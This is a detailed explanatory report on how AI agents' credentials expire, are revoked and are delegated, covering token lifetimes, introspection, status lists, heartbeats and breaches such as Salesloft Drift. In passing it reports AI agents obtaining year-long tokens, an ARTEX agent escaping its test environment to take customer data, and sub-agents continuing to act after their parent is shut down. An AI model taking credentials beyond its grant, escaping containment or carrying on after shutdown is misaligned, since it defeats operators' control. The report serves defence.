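The broker also puts many credentials in one place, so an intruder who takes it over may get all of them. Using a broker is still usually better than giving the credentials to the agents, because a company can protect and monitor one small program more easily than dozens of agents that read text from strangers. But a badly maintained broker could be worse than none, especially if each agent would otherwise hold only one narrow credential.

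A broker also slows every request. Suppose the reporting agent sends its requests one after another, each taking a tenth of a second, and the broker adds 20 milliseconds to each. The 216,000 requests now take 7.2 hours, so the agent's permission runs out before it finishes. It could avoid this by sending several requests at once. Rashidi reports an overhead of under 30% on most queries tested with IsolateGPT, a system that isolates an agent's components and controls how they interact. IsolateGPT does more than a broker, so that figure is only a rough guide to a broker's overhead.

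Capability systems have the same problem with long chains of forwarders. Miller and colleagues describe two operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, that store the result of following a chain so that later requests are faster. A broker can similarly store a recent decision to allow an agent's requests, but revoking access then also requires clearing the stored decision.

Some services accept only a raw key, and some programs won't start without one. If the program sends the key with each request, the operator can often give it a dummy key, which the broker replaces with the real one as the request passes through. If the connection is encrypted, the broker must be able to decrypt the request to replace the key.

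This doesn't work if the program uses the key on its own machine, for example to sign a file. The operator then has to move the signing to the broker or let the agent hold the key. If the agent must hold it, the key should allow as little as possible and expire soon.

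## Credentials that expire by themselves

If an agent has to hold a credential, the issuer can at least make it expire soon, so that access ends without anyone having to notice a problem, decide to revoke the credential or send a message. A shorter lifetime leaves an agent or a thief less time to misuse the credential, but the agent has to renew it more often, and much of the protection depends on who can renew it.

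### How a credential ends without a message

In a common design, the issuer writes an expiry time into the token and then signs it, so changing the time invalidates the signature. At each request, the database compares the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting the issuer, and refuses the token if the time has passed.

Revocation usually depends on a message, and Li and Feigenbaum point out in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* that a service may go on accepting the credential if the message never reaches it. A thief may also have a key long before anyone discovers the theft, and revocation can't help during that time. A token with a 15-minute lifetime stops working within 15 minutes of being stolen, even if nobody ever learns of the theft.

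Web browsers used to enforce expiry more strictly than revocation. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) describes how browsers checked the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a browser couldn't reach the issuer to check for revocation, it usually accepted the certificate anyway, which engineers call failing open. An attacker on the network could therefore defeat revocation by blocking the check. Browsers were designed this way because some networks, such as airport Wi-Fi, may require the user to pay on a login page before the browser can reach anything else, including the issuer. The expiry check failed closed, because every major browser warned the user if the end date had passed.

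Expiry depends on the clock of the service that checks the token. If a database's clock is ten minutes slow, a 15-minute token works for 25 minutes. Services often accept tokens for a short time after expiry, such as a minute, so that small clock errors don't make them refuse valid tokens.

The service also has to keep checking the credential after the agent connects. Some databases check only when a program opens a connection. If the customer database works this way, the reporting agent can connect in the fourteenth minute and keep reading for hours after its token expires. To prevent this, the operator has to make the database check every request or close each connection when its token expires.

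### Access tokens, refresh tokens and short-lived certificates

The reporting agent's job lasts six hours, but its access token doesn't have to. The issuer can give it a 15-minute access token and a refresh token that lasts for the whole job. Renewal then works like this:

1. Shortly before the access token expires, the agent's program sends the refresh token to the issuer and proves its own identity.
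2. The issuer checks that the refresh token is valid. It can also check other things, such as whether the job is still open.
3. If the checks succeed, the issuer creates a new 15-minute access token.
4. If they fail, the agent gets nothing, and the database refuses its requests once the current access token expires.

The program sends the access token to the database ten times a second, so copies may end up in the database's logs. It uses the refresh token only about once every 15 minutes, but a copy of that token is more dangerous because a thief who can also pass the identity check can keep renewing. Some issuers therefore replace the refresh token at every renewal. If the agent and a thief both try to renew, one of them will present an old refresh token, which alerts the issuer to the copy.

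Certificates can be short-lived too. Topalovic and colleagues proposed that a website's certificate last only four days and that a program on the site's server fetch a new one every day. The issuer revokes the certificate by not renewing it. The researchers chose four days because browsers already stored revocation responses for about that long.

In this design, the new certificate contains the same public key as the old one, so it also works for a thief who has copied the matching private key. A site shows its certificate to every visitor, so the thief can pick up each new one and keep impersonating the site until somebody notices and stops the renewals. Expiry shuts out an unnoticed thief only if the key changes with each renewal.

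For agents, South suggests SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs short-lived, automatically renewed identities so that they don't need fixed API keys. SPIFFE relies on a company controlling the machines its agents run on, so it is harder to use between companies.

### How long a token outlasts permission

Suppose the manager cancels the report and the issuer refuses the next renewal. The agent's current access token still works until its end time. If its lifetime is L and the manager cancels at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. On average it is L/2. At ten requests a second, the agent can still make this many requests:

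| Token lifetime | Further requests, on average | Further requests, at most | Renewals a second for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 15 minutes | 4,500 | 9,000 | 33 |
| 60 minutes | 18,000 | 36,000 | 8 |
| 6 hours | 108,000 | 216,000 | 1.4 |

A one-minute allowance for clock error adds 600 requests to each of these figures.

The last column shows the load on the issuer. If N agents each renew every L seconds, the issuer handles N/L renewals a second, so 30,000 agents with 5-minute (300-second) tokens generate 100 renewals a second. Halving the lifetime halves the number of further requests a revoked agent can make but doubles the issuer's load.

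These figures assume that each agent renews at the last moment. In practice it has to renew a little earlier, which increases both the time a cancelled agent has left and the number of renewals the issuer handles. If agents renew 5-minute tokens every four minutes, a cancelled agent has between one and five minutes left, or three on average, and the issuer handles 125 renewals a second. A four-day certificate that a site renews daily has three and a half days left on average, rather than two.

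Early renewal gives the operator time to deal with an outage at the issuer. Topalovic and colleagues note that an attacker would have to keep the issuer offline for days before sites with four-day certificates went down. With five-minute tokens renewed every four minutes, the first agents stop after one minute of outage and the last after five. A company that wants very short lifetimes therefore needs a very reliable issuer.

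### Whether expiry can replace revocation

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest (1998) made an early case for relying on new certificates instead of lists of revoked ones. He argued that the party accepting a certificate bears the risk of a wrong decision and should therefore decide how recent the evidence must be. The simplest recent evidence is a newly issued certificate. If the badge reader at a sensitive room accepts only proof of employment at most a day old, someone who lost their job last week can't provide it. An issuer could then guarantee that a certificate is "good until the expiration date. Period." The badge reader would never have to check for revocation.

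Rivest acknowledged that issuers might be tempted to make lifetimes too long. He suggested giving a certificate two dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first date, and nobody should accept it after the second. Between the two, a careful service could ask for a newer certificate. The customer database could similarly accept an hour-old token for ordinary reads but require one issued in the last five minutes for a bulk export.

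McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"* that revocation lists are the most efficient method in some environments. Li and Feigenbaum agree with Rivest that the accepting party bears the main risk, but they think lists work well in cases such as an internal server that handles requests from many employees.

Rivest also treated stolen keys separately, proposing a network of bureaus that would collect reports of compromised keys and issue "certificates of health" for the others. His proposal therefore keeps a way to end a key's use early, but somebody would still have to notice the theft and report it.

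Letting an agent's credentials expire can replace revoking them only if every renewal needs fresh approval, the agent can't renew them itself, and the company can tolerate whatever the agent could do before they expire.

Ordinary renewal doesn't involve fresh approval. The program sends the refresh token, and the issuer may check only that it is valid. If the manager cancels the report but nobody tells the issuer, the agent can keep renewing until the six hours end, so the short tokens are no better than a single six-hour one. Asking the manager to approve every renewal would mean a request every 15 minutes, and South warns that people who get too many such requests start approving them by reflex. Having the issuer check the job's record automatically is more practical, but it works only if the manager cancels the job in that record.

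An agent may also be able to renew its credentials without approval. If it can create tokens at the issuer, or has found a credential that lets it do so, the short lifetime of its original token hardly matters. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, described later, agents obtained tokens that were valid for a year.

Topalovic and colleagues suggest a partial defence for certificates. The issuer's signing hardware refuses to sign any certificate that lasts more than a few days, and browsers refuse a long-lived certificate from a site that has used short-lived ones. The customer database could similarly refuse any token that lasts more than 15 minutes. Someone who broke into the issuer then couldn't take a token that lasts a year. They would have to return every 15 minutes for a new one, which would make them more likely to be caught.

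The harm an agent can do before its token expires depends on what each request can do. If each request returns one customer's record, a 15-minute token exposes at most 9,000 more records. If the agent can export the whole table or pay an invoice, a single request may do serious harm, and no practical token lifetime is short enough to prevent it.

Issuers and browser makers had a related debate in 2015 about exempting short-lived certificates from revocation rules. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot* discussion, one participant objected that this would create "an un-revocable class of certificates". The security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that operators can use both short lifetimes and revocation, because browsers that check for revocation also check short-lived certificates.

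Using both expiry and revocation seems right for most agents. Expiry limits the harm even if nobody notices a problem, and revocation can end it sooner if someone does. A company might reasonably rely on 5-minute tokens alone for an agent that reads only customer counts by region, provided the issuer checks the job at each renewal. It shouldn't rely on them alone for an agent that makes payments.

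### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to take data from many of these companies. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers had both access and refresh tokens and were active from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's researchers told The Hacker News they knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

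SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data, looking especially for keys to other services such as Amazon's cloud. They didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) updated Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, on 28 August to say that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift's email connection. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

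Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that the breach began between March and June 2025, when the attackers got into the GitHub account of Salesloft, the company behind Drift. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens there, many of which were months old but still worked. Kolhe, who works for Okta, argues that agents should have short-lived credentials that renew only while there is a reason for access.

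Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped this theft, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. If access tokens had lasted 15 minutes, the attackers would have had to renew them about 960 times in ten days, which a program can easily do. Requiring customers to renew their approval might not have helped those still using Drift either, because they had no reason to refuse until they learned of the theft. Expiry would have helped most where a company had stopped using Drift but left the connection in place.

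Revocation ended the access. Çelebi (2025) reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access and that Drift was removed from Salesforce's app marketplace. These steps didn't affect any cloud keys the attackers had found in the exported data, so customers had to replace those separately.

A similar breach followed in 2026 at the web-hosting company Vercel. According to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, an employee had connected an AI tool with overly broad permissions, and an attacker then compromised the tool's vendor.

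### Limiting the number of operations

A fast agent can do a lot of harm in a few minutes. South considers time limits alone a poor fit for such agents and proposes also limiting how many operations a credential allows. With such a limit, the operator knows the maximum number of operations that could still go through if revocation is late.

Suppose the reporting agent's token allows 9,000 requests. At ten requests a second, it lasts as long as a 15-minute token. If someone takes over the agent and sends 1,000 requests a second, a 15-minute token allows up to 900,000 requests, while the request-limited token still allows only 9,000. But a thief who makes one request a day could use the request-limited token for more than 24 years, so it also needs an expiry time.

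A limit on the number of requests is harder to enforce than an end time, which any server can check by itself. If the limit is 9,000 requests and the database runs on four servers that count separately, the agent can make 36,000. To prevent this, the servers have to share one count, or a broker has to receive and count all the requests.

A single query may return one row or the whole customer table, so it may be better to limit rows than requests, or to limit money for purchases. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes signed tokens that can include both a time limit and a budget. In its example, a user gives a travel agent program $5,000 for a trip, and the program allots $1,500 of that to flights. The token contains the limit but not what the agent has already spent, so the agent could spend $1,500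 at each airline unless the airlines share a record of the spending.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

Some jobs take much longer than any sensible token lifetime. South gives the example of an agent that sets up accounts, equipment and benefits for a new employee over days or weeks. Access tokens tied to a person's login session would expire long before the agent finished. South proposes giving such an agent a lasting identity of its own, which it can use to get new tokens. But anyone who takes over that identity can also keep getting tokens until the operator removes the identity.

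A person can still approve a long job periodically. South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which a program requests approval and the user answers on their own device while the program continues with other work. An operator could use it to approve credential renewals. Over three weeks, daily requests would require 21 decisions, which a manager can reasonably consider, while requests every 15 minutes would require 2,016.

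A single operation can also outlast its token. Suppose the reporting agent has a 15-minute token and starts an export that takes 40 minutes. If the database checks the token only at the start, the export continues for at least 25 minutes after the token expires. If the database stops the export at expiry, the agent may never finish it. One solution is to split the export into parts that each take a few minutes and have the database check the agent's current token before each part.

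### Agents that nobody uses

Expiry is especially useful for agents that people set up and forget, because nobody is likely to think of revoking their access. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports that 65.4% of agentic chatbots (those with access to company systems) had never been used but still had active access. Token Security sells tools for managing such agents. Its figures come from its own customers and it gives no sample size, so they may not apply to companies in general.

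Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that many organisations treat agents as disposable experiments. Business users often create them, so it can be unclear who is responsible for removing their access.

According to a figure Kolhe cites from OWASP, a software security non-profit, credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are last needed. Kolhe doesn't explain how OWASP measured this. If the need for a credential ended at a random moment in its lifetime, a fixed lifetime of 94 days would produce the same average.

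An issuer can cut off unused agents by renewing a credential only when somebody uses the agent. If a chatbot has a 30-day credential and nobody opens it in that time, its access ends. But if the platform renews credentials in the background even when nobody uses the chatbot, the access never lapses. Under use-based renewal, a chatbot that someone needs only twice a year loses its access between uses, and its owner has to approve it again each time.

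This approach also requires credentials that expire. Token Security found that 51% of the external actions of agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. These are often API keys that someone has pasted into the chatbot's settings, and many of them keep working until somebody revokes them.

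## Revocation before expiry and how services learn of it

When an operator revokes a credential before it expires, the issuer updates its records, but the services that accept the credential still have to learn of the revocation.

### Why a revoked token still passes the check

Revoking a token doesn't change its signature or expiry time. If the customer database checks only those two things, it can't detect the revocation and keeps returning rows.

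To make revocation effective, the database also needs some information that is newer than the token.

The RFC 7009 standard defines a request that a program can use to revoke a token it holds, by sending the token to the issuer. This suits an agent that has finished its job. An operator who distrusts the agent can't rely on it to make this request and normally has to revoke the token through the issuer's administrative controls.

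*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) lists several shortcomings of RFC 7009 for agents. Each request covers only one token and can't include a reason, and the issuer's reply doesn't give details of what it revoked. The standard also has no way to notify the services that accept the token.

### Asking the issuer at each request

One remedy is for the database to ask the issuer about the token every time, which engineers call introspection. The standard for it is RFC 7662, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). For the reporting agent, it works like this:

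1. The agent sends a query and its token to the database.
2. The database sends the token over an encrypted connection to a special address at the issuer.
3. The issuer looks up the token and replies whether it is active. According to the IETF's *OAuth Introspection* (2015), this commonly means that the issuer created the token, that it has not expired, that nobody has revoked it and that it is valid at the service asking.
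4. The database runs the query only if the token is active.

If services check each token with the issuer on every request, a token revoked after two hours fails on the agent's next request. But the issuer then has to handle a check for every request. If 30,000 agents each make ten requests a second, that is 300,000 checks a second, compared with 33 renewals a second for 15-minute tokens.

The database can reduce this load by caching each answer for a minute. The issuer then receives at most 500 queries a second, but a revoked agent can make up to 600 more requests. Participants in an IETF discussion of an early draft considered wording to allow such caching, though one questioned whether the web's usual caching rules would help with this type of request.

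*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives a revocation delay of 15 to 60 minutes for token introspection. That is the typical lifetime of an access token, so the figure describes a service that doesn't check the token again before it expires. A service that checks on every request learns of a revocation with almost no delay.

### Status lists and pushed events

The issuer can also number its credentials and publish a signed status list with one bit for each, which is 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it is revoked. A list for a million credentials takes up only 125 kilobytes before compression. The database might download the list every five minutes and look up the agent's bit at each request.

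The issuer's load now depends on how many services download the list, not on how many requests the agents make. But the reporting agent may keep its access for up to five minutes after revocation, long enough to make 3,000 requests.

With pushed events, the issuer notifies services when something changes. OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages for this, including one for a revoked session. The issuer signs the message and sends it to subscribed services. Each service checks the signature, then stops accepting requests from the revoked session. Services can also periodically request new messages, as *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes.

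Pushing revocation events causes little traffic, because most credentials are never revoked early. But if a message gets lost, the database looks the same as it would if nobody had revoked anything that day.

An operator cutting off an agent usually wants to revoke all its credentials at once. A draft standard called Global Token Revocation would let the issuer revoke every credential an account holds. According to Liu and colleagues, a successful request under the draft does not mean that revocation is complete, and the issuer may send a notification when it is.

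Chen and Su propose something similar for agents. The operator sends the issuer the agent's identifier and a reason, and the issuer revokes all of that agent's tokens. The operator can instead suspend the agent for a set number of seconds or remove only some of its permissions. The request can also cover the agent's sub-agents.

The issuer's reply includes the number of tokens revoked and any failures. In Chen and Su's example, the issuer revokes 15 tokens, sends 15 events and reports the status as "completed". That status covers only the issuer's own steps, and the services may not have acted on the events yet. The proposal is at an early stage, and its section on security is still blank.

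### Accepting or refusing when the network is down

A database that can't reach the issuer can't check whether the agent's token has been revoked. Accepting the token risks serving an agent that the operator has already cut off, but refusing it may stop legitimate work.

Accepting the token during the outage does less expected harm than refusing it if p × M is less than S, where p is the chance that somebody misuses the token during the outage, M is the harm from misuse, and S is the harm from stopping the agent's work.

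If refusing an agent access to a calendar for an hour costs $200 in lost work, and misuse would do $500 of harm, accepting its credentials is cheaper unless the chance of misuse is above 40%. The threshold is much lower for an agent that reads model weights, the numbers that training produces. If refusing it delays a job at a cost of $20,000, but a stolen copy would do $200 million of harm, accepting is cheaper only if the chance of misuse is below 1 in 10,000.

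An attacker may also have caused the outage, as in the blocked certificate checks described earlier, so misuse is more likely while the service is cut off. A calendar service can therefore reasonably keep accepting tokens it can't check for an hour or so and then stop. A service that hands out model weights should refuse requests as soon as it can't check tokens, because nobody can take back a copy. The customer database could allow single lookups during a short outage but refuse bulk exports.

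Deochake proposes a way for a disconnected service to keep checking whether an agent has been revoked. The agent's parent, such as the program that started it, signs a short statement called a heartbeat every few seconds. The agent includes a recent heartbeat when it proves its identity. The service checks the signature and the heartbeat's age, using only a stored public key and its own clock. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the service soon refuses the agent because its last heartbeat is too old.

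The longest possible delay is the sum of the maximum age the service accepts, the time between heartbeats, and any clock error. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, Deochake puts this delay at 40 seconds. That is 1/90 of the lifetime of the one-hour token used as the paper's OAuth baseline, although operators can issue much shorter tokens.

Heartbeats reduce reliability, because a service refuses an agent that loses contact with its parent even if nobody revoked the agent's credentials. Deochake reports reducing such wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss by preparing heartbeats in advance, sending them by several routes and allowing a grace period. The method also fails if somebody steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can keep signing heartbeats. The operator then has to contact every service to withdraw the key.

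The table compares these methods for 30,000 agents that each make ten requests a second.

| Method | Delay after the issuer revokes | Load | If the network is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation at the issuer only, for one token or a whole agent | The rest of the token's lifetime | One request per revocation | The service accepts the token until it expires |
| Introspection at every request | Almost none | 300,000 questions a second | The service has to accept or refuse without an answer |
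| Introspection with answers saved for a minute | Up to 1 minute | Up to 500 questions a second | The same, once the saved answer is a minute old |
| Status list downloaded every five minutes | Up to 5 minutes | One download per service every five minutes | The service has only an old list |
| Pushed events | Usually short, but up to the rest of the token's lifetime if a message is lost | One message per service for each revocation | The service receives no message and accepts the token |
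| Heartbeats every ten seconds | Up to 40 seconds | Up to 3,000 heartbeats a second | The service can still check, and refuses agents without a fresh heartbeat |

Operators can combine these methods. Pushing revocation events and issuing 15-minute tokens seems sensible for the reporting agent, since most revocations then take effect quickly and a lost message delays revocation by at most 15 minutes.

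### Why an acknowledgement is not enough

Even if a service confirms that it received the revocation, the agent may still be able to act. Many companies put gateways between agents and their tools, and each gateway may store its own record of what an agent can do. Liu and colleagues divide revocation in such a system into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed message.
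3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver checks the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the agent and confirms this.
6. Nothing the agent attempts through those gateways takes effect during a set period of observation.

A test of the gap between storing a revocation message and blocking the agent used Keycloak, an open-source identity server, with two receivers that each passed messages to four gateways. The test cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, revoked an agent's session and then replayed 225 tool calls, each of which wrote a file or a database row.

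Both receivers acknowledged and stored the message, but 112 of the 225 calls went through. This happened in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. When the message reached every gateway, no calls went through. The 112 calls were those assigned to the four disconnected gateways, so the figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

In the experiment, the receivers' replies were the same whether or not the gateways blocked the agent, so the issuer can't use them to detect this failure. Liu and colleagues therefore require confirmation from every gateway and a separate check that no further files or database rows have appeared.

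In another test, a live agent running on gpt-4.1-mini, an older small model, had its session revoked after its first tool call. When the revocation message reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the message stopped at a receiver and did not reach the gateways, they allowed 344 later calls, and 145 changes took effect.

An operator can do a simpler version of this check by presenting the revoked token at every gateway and confirming that each one refuses it. This misses any gateway the operator has forgotten about.

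### The four parts of the exposure window

The exposure window is the time from the first misuse of access to the last action it permits. It has four parts:

- **Detection** lasts from the first misuse until somebody, or a monitoring program, notices it.
- **Decision** lasts until the operator tells the issuer to revoke the credential.
- **Propagation** lasts until every relying service refuses the credential.
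- **Completion** lasts until requests already under way have finished or the service has cancelled them.

Suppose a thief copies the reporting agent's token and starts using it at 14:00, at ten requests a second. A monitoring program raises an alert at 14:20, and the engineer on duty investigates and revokes the token at 14:35. At 14:39 the thief starts a 13-minute export. The database downloads a new status list at 14:40 and refuses the token from then on, but the export keeps running and the last data leaves at 14:52.

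| Part | From | To | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14:00 | 14:20 | 20 |
| Decision | 14:20 | 14:35 | 15 |
| Propagation | 14:35 | 14:40 | 5 |
| Completion | 14:40 | 14:52 | 12 |
| Exposure window | 14:00 | 14:52 | 52 |

The thief made up to 24,000 requests in the first 40 minutes, in addition to the export. Replacing the status list with introspection would save at most 5 of the 52 minutes. Getting the engineer's decision within one minute would save 14 minutes, and having the database cancel exports when it refuses their token would save 12. Faster propagation matters most for operators who already detect misuse and respond to it quickly.

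### Measured delays after deleting a key

Propagation can take much longer than five minutes. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon ran ten trials over two days, each time creating a Google Cloud API key, deleting it and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of around 16.

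| Credential | Time it still worked after deletion |
|---|---|
| Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| Amazon cloud access key | About 4 seconds |

Leon cites the Amazon figure from earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae. During those four seconds, a deleted key could still create new credentials, so even a very short delay can let an agent or a thief keep access.

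The Google API keys didn't stop working everywhere at once, because Google's servers received the deletion at different times. A thief whose request failed could therefore try again and might succeed. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In a separate test from three regions, the median success rate over the whole period was about 49% from the eastern United States and western Europe, and 22% from Southeast Asia.

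If the reporting agent used such a key and half its requests succeeded for 16 minutes after deletion, it could make about 4,800 requests that succeed. Leon notes that the delay might be longer for someone sending requests faster.

Google closed Leon's report without a fix and, as Leon understands it, considers the delay a known property of the system. Leon objects that the deletion dialog says a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". The delay may well be a reasonable tradeoff for a fast global service, but an operator who believes the dialog may stop watching the key too soon. Leon advises treating deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's traffic during that time.

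### How fast attackers use leaked secrets

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* reported that attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks on computer systems. The agents searched GitHub for the secrets that OAuth applications use to prove their identity, then signed in as those applications.

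Within five minutes of starting its search, one agent had found a secret, signed in and begun taking data from a key vault, a service that stores keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. The agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

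Even if the owner of that secret had responded as quickly as the engineer in the example above, the agent would have been taking data long before anyone noticed. However, Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was one observed case, not an average. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a slower case from Google, in which attackers got from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. One group using ARTEX took just under three hours to get from choosing targets to privileged access.

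GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested how well such an agent searches. According to the Help Net Security article, which a GitGuardian employee wrote, researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository and gave the repository to a version of ARTEX without a dedicated secret scanner. The agent started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. In every run where it investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials.

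The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only discovery. Microsoft's case shows that an agent can also use credentials it finds. An operator therefore can't rely on a model refusing to use a leaked key, especially as attackers can choose their model.

One of the planted keys had been removed from the code in the next revision, but the agent found it in the repository's history. GitGuardian also reports that over 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Those keys can stay exposed for years, and nearly all of that time passes before anyone detects the exposure and decides to revoke them.

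Agents like these may be easier to detect than careful human attackers. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does not hide its activity by default. Its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs. One group's attempt to guess passwords produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins.

An agent with a valid secret doesn't have to guess credentials, and its sign-in looks like the real application's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may be harder to detect. Logs only help if someone watches them. When a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS, the company acknowledged that it had been slow to detect the agent's requests.

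### Automatic revocation

When a token appears in public, an issuer can revoke it without waiting for a person to decide. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, in *Securing non-human identities*, describe how the internet company Cloudflare does this with GitHub:

1. Cloudflare gives each new token a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a short value computed from the rest of the token.
2. GitHub scans every change to the code it hosts for strings in this format, and uses the checksum to rule out lookalikes.
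3. If GitHub finds a token in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token.
4. Cloudflare emails the owner, who can then create a new token.

If the token is in a private repository, GitHub only notifies the owner, who has to decide what to do. This difference makes sense because a private repository may have only a few trusted readers, while anyone may have copied a token from a public page. Revoking the token without warning could also stop a program that people depend on.

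Scanning can't find a token that an agent reveals in a chat, as happened to METR, or one that it types into a stranger's web form. Cloudflare's older tokens still work, and their format is harder for scanners to recognise.

Automatic revocation is harder to justify when the only evidence is unusual behaviour. Suppose a monitoring program wrongly flags each agent once every thousand hours on average. With 30,000 agents running, automatic revocation would cut off about 30 legitimate agents every hour. A temporary suspension, like the one in Chen and Su's proposal, does less damage because the agent can continue with the same credentials once someone has cleared it. Suspension also stops the agent while the operator investigates, which shortens the exposure window by most of the time the operator takes to decide.

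### Notifying the people an agent deals with

The law of agency, which covers people acting on behalf of others, has a similar problem with notice. Under the doctrine of apparent authority in common-law countries, a supplier who has dealt with a company's buyer can usually keep relying on the buyer's authority after the company withdraws it, until someone notifies the supplier or the supplier has another reason to know. It is less clear how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents, since an AI agent is not a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not under what legal authority it acted. A company that revokes a purchasing agent's credentials should therefore also tell the agent's suppliers. An order the agent emailed a minute earlier may still be in a supplier's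 inbox, and the supplier won't check a token before filling it.

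## Revoking an agent that has delegated work or started it

Revoking the reporting agent's own token doesn't necessarily stop work it has already delegated, queued or scheduled. When the manager cancels the report after two hours, the agent's two sub-agents may be halfway through their parts of it. The agent may also have queued an export and scheduled another query for the next morning.

### How authority passes to a sub-agent

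Delegation means passing some of an agent's authority to another agent or program. A sub-agent can get its own token from the issuer or from its parent, instead of using a copy of its parent's token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) is the standard for getting one from the issuer:

1. The sub-agent sends the issuer the reporting agent's token, along with a token of its own that identifies it.
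2. The issuer checks both tokens and decides whether the reporting agent may delegate to this sub-agent.
3. The issuer creates a new token, usually with fewer permissions. The token can name both the person the work is for and the sub-agent doing it.
4. The sub-agent uses the new token at the database.

The standard doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if the issuer revokes the reporting agent's token, the sub-agents' tokens still work unless the company has set up its issuer to revoke them too. South argues that agents should act under tokens that identify them separately from the user. If the sub-agents' tokens named only the manager, the issuer would find it hard to cut off one sub-agent without affecting the manager and the other sub-agents.

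*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The token relies on a function that turns its inputs into a short code, and nobody can work out the inputs from the code.

1. The issuer and the database share a secret key K. The issuer gives the reporting agent a token number n and the code s₀ = F(K, n).
2. To narrow the token, the agent writes a restriction r, such as "European customers only", and computes s₁ = F(s₀, r). It gives the sub-agent n, r and s₁ but not s₀.
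3. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove r, because it would need s₀.
4. The database computes F(F(K, n), r), checks that the result equals s₁, and applies the restriction.

Every token narrowed in this way contains n, so all of them stop working once the database rejects n, even if the issuer was never notified of them. Revoking one sub-agent's token without revoking the others is harder, because the issuer has no record of each one. With token exchange, the issuer can easily revoke one sub-agent's token but may miss other sub-agents' tokens when it revokes the parent's.

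Limiting what a sub-agent receives reduces the harm it can do if revocation misses it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, requires that a sub-agent's permissions, scope, budget and end time stay within its parent's. The combined budgets of sub-agents working at the same time must also fit within what the parent has left. If the reporting agent has 100,000 requests left, it can give its two sub-agents 60,000 and 40,000, but not 60,000 each.

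The limit on end times is based on when the parent's authority was due to end, so it doesn't help if the manager cancels the report early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends checking current authority at every privileged action and not treating another agent's request as proof of permission.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Deochake calls a sub-agent a zombie if services still accept its credentials after the operator has revoked or shut down its parent. The zombie window is the longest time this can last. In Deochake's example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens and then begins producing insecure code. The operator stops the assistant, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

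Deochake's remedy is the heartbeat scheme described earlier, in which a sub-agent needs a recent signed statement from its parent to prove its identity. The sub-agent's credential contains a fingerprint computed from the parent's public heartbeat key and the sub-agent's name, so a service can detect a sub-agent that tries to use another parent's heartbeat after its own parent has stopped.

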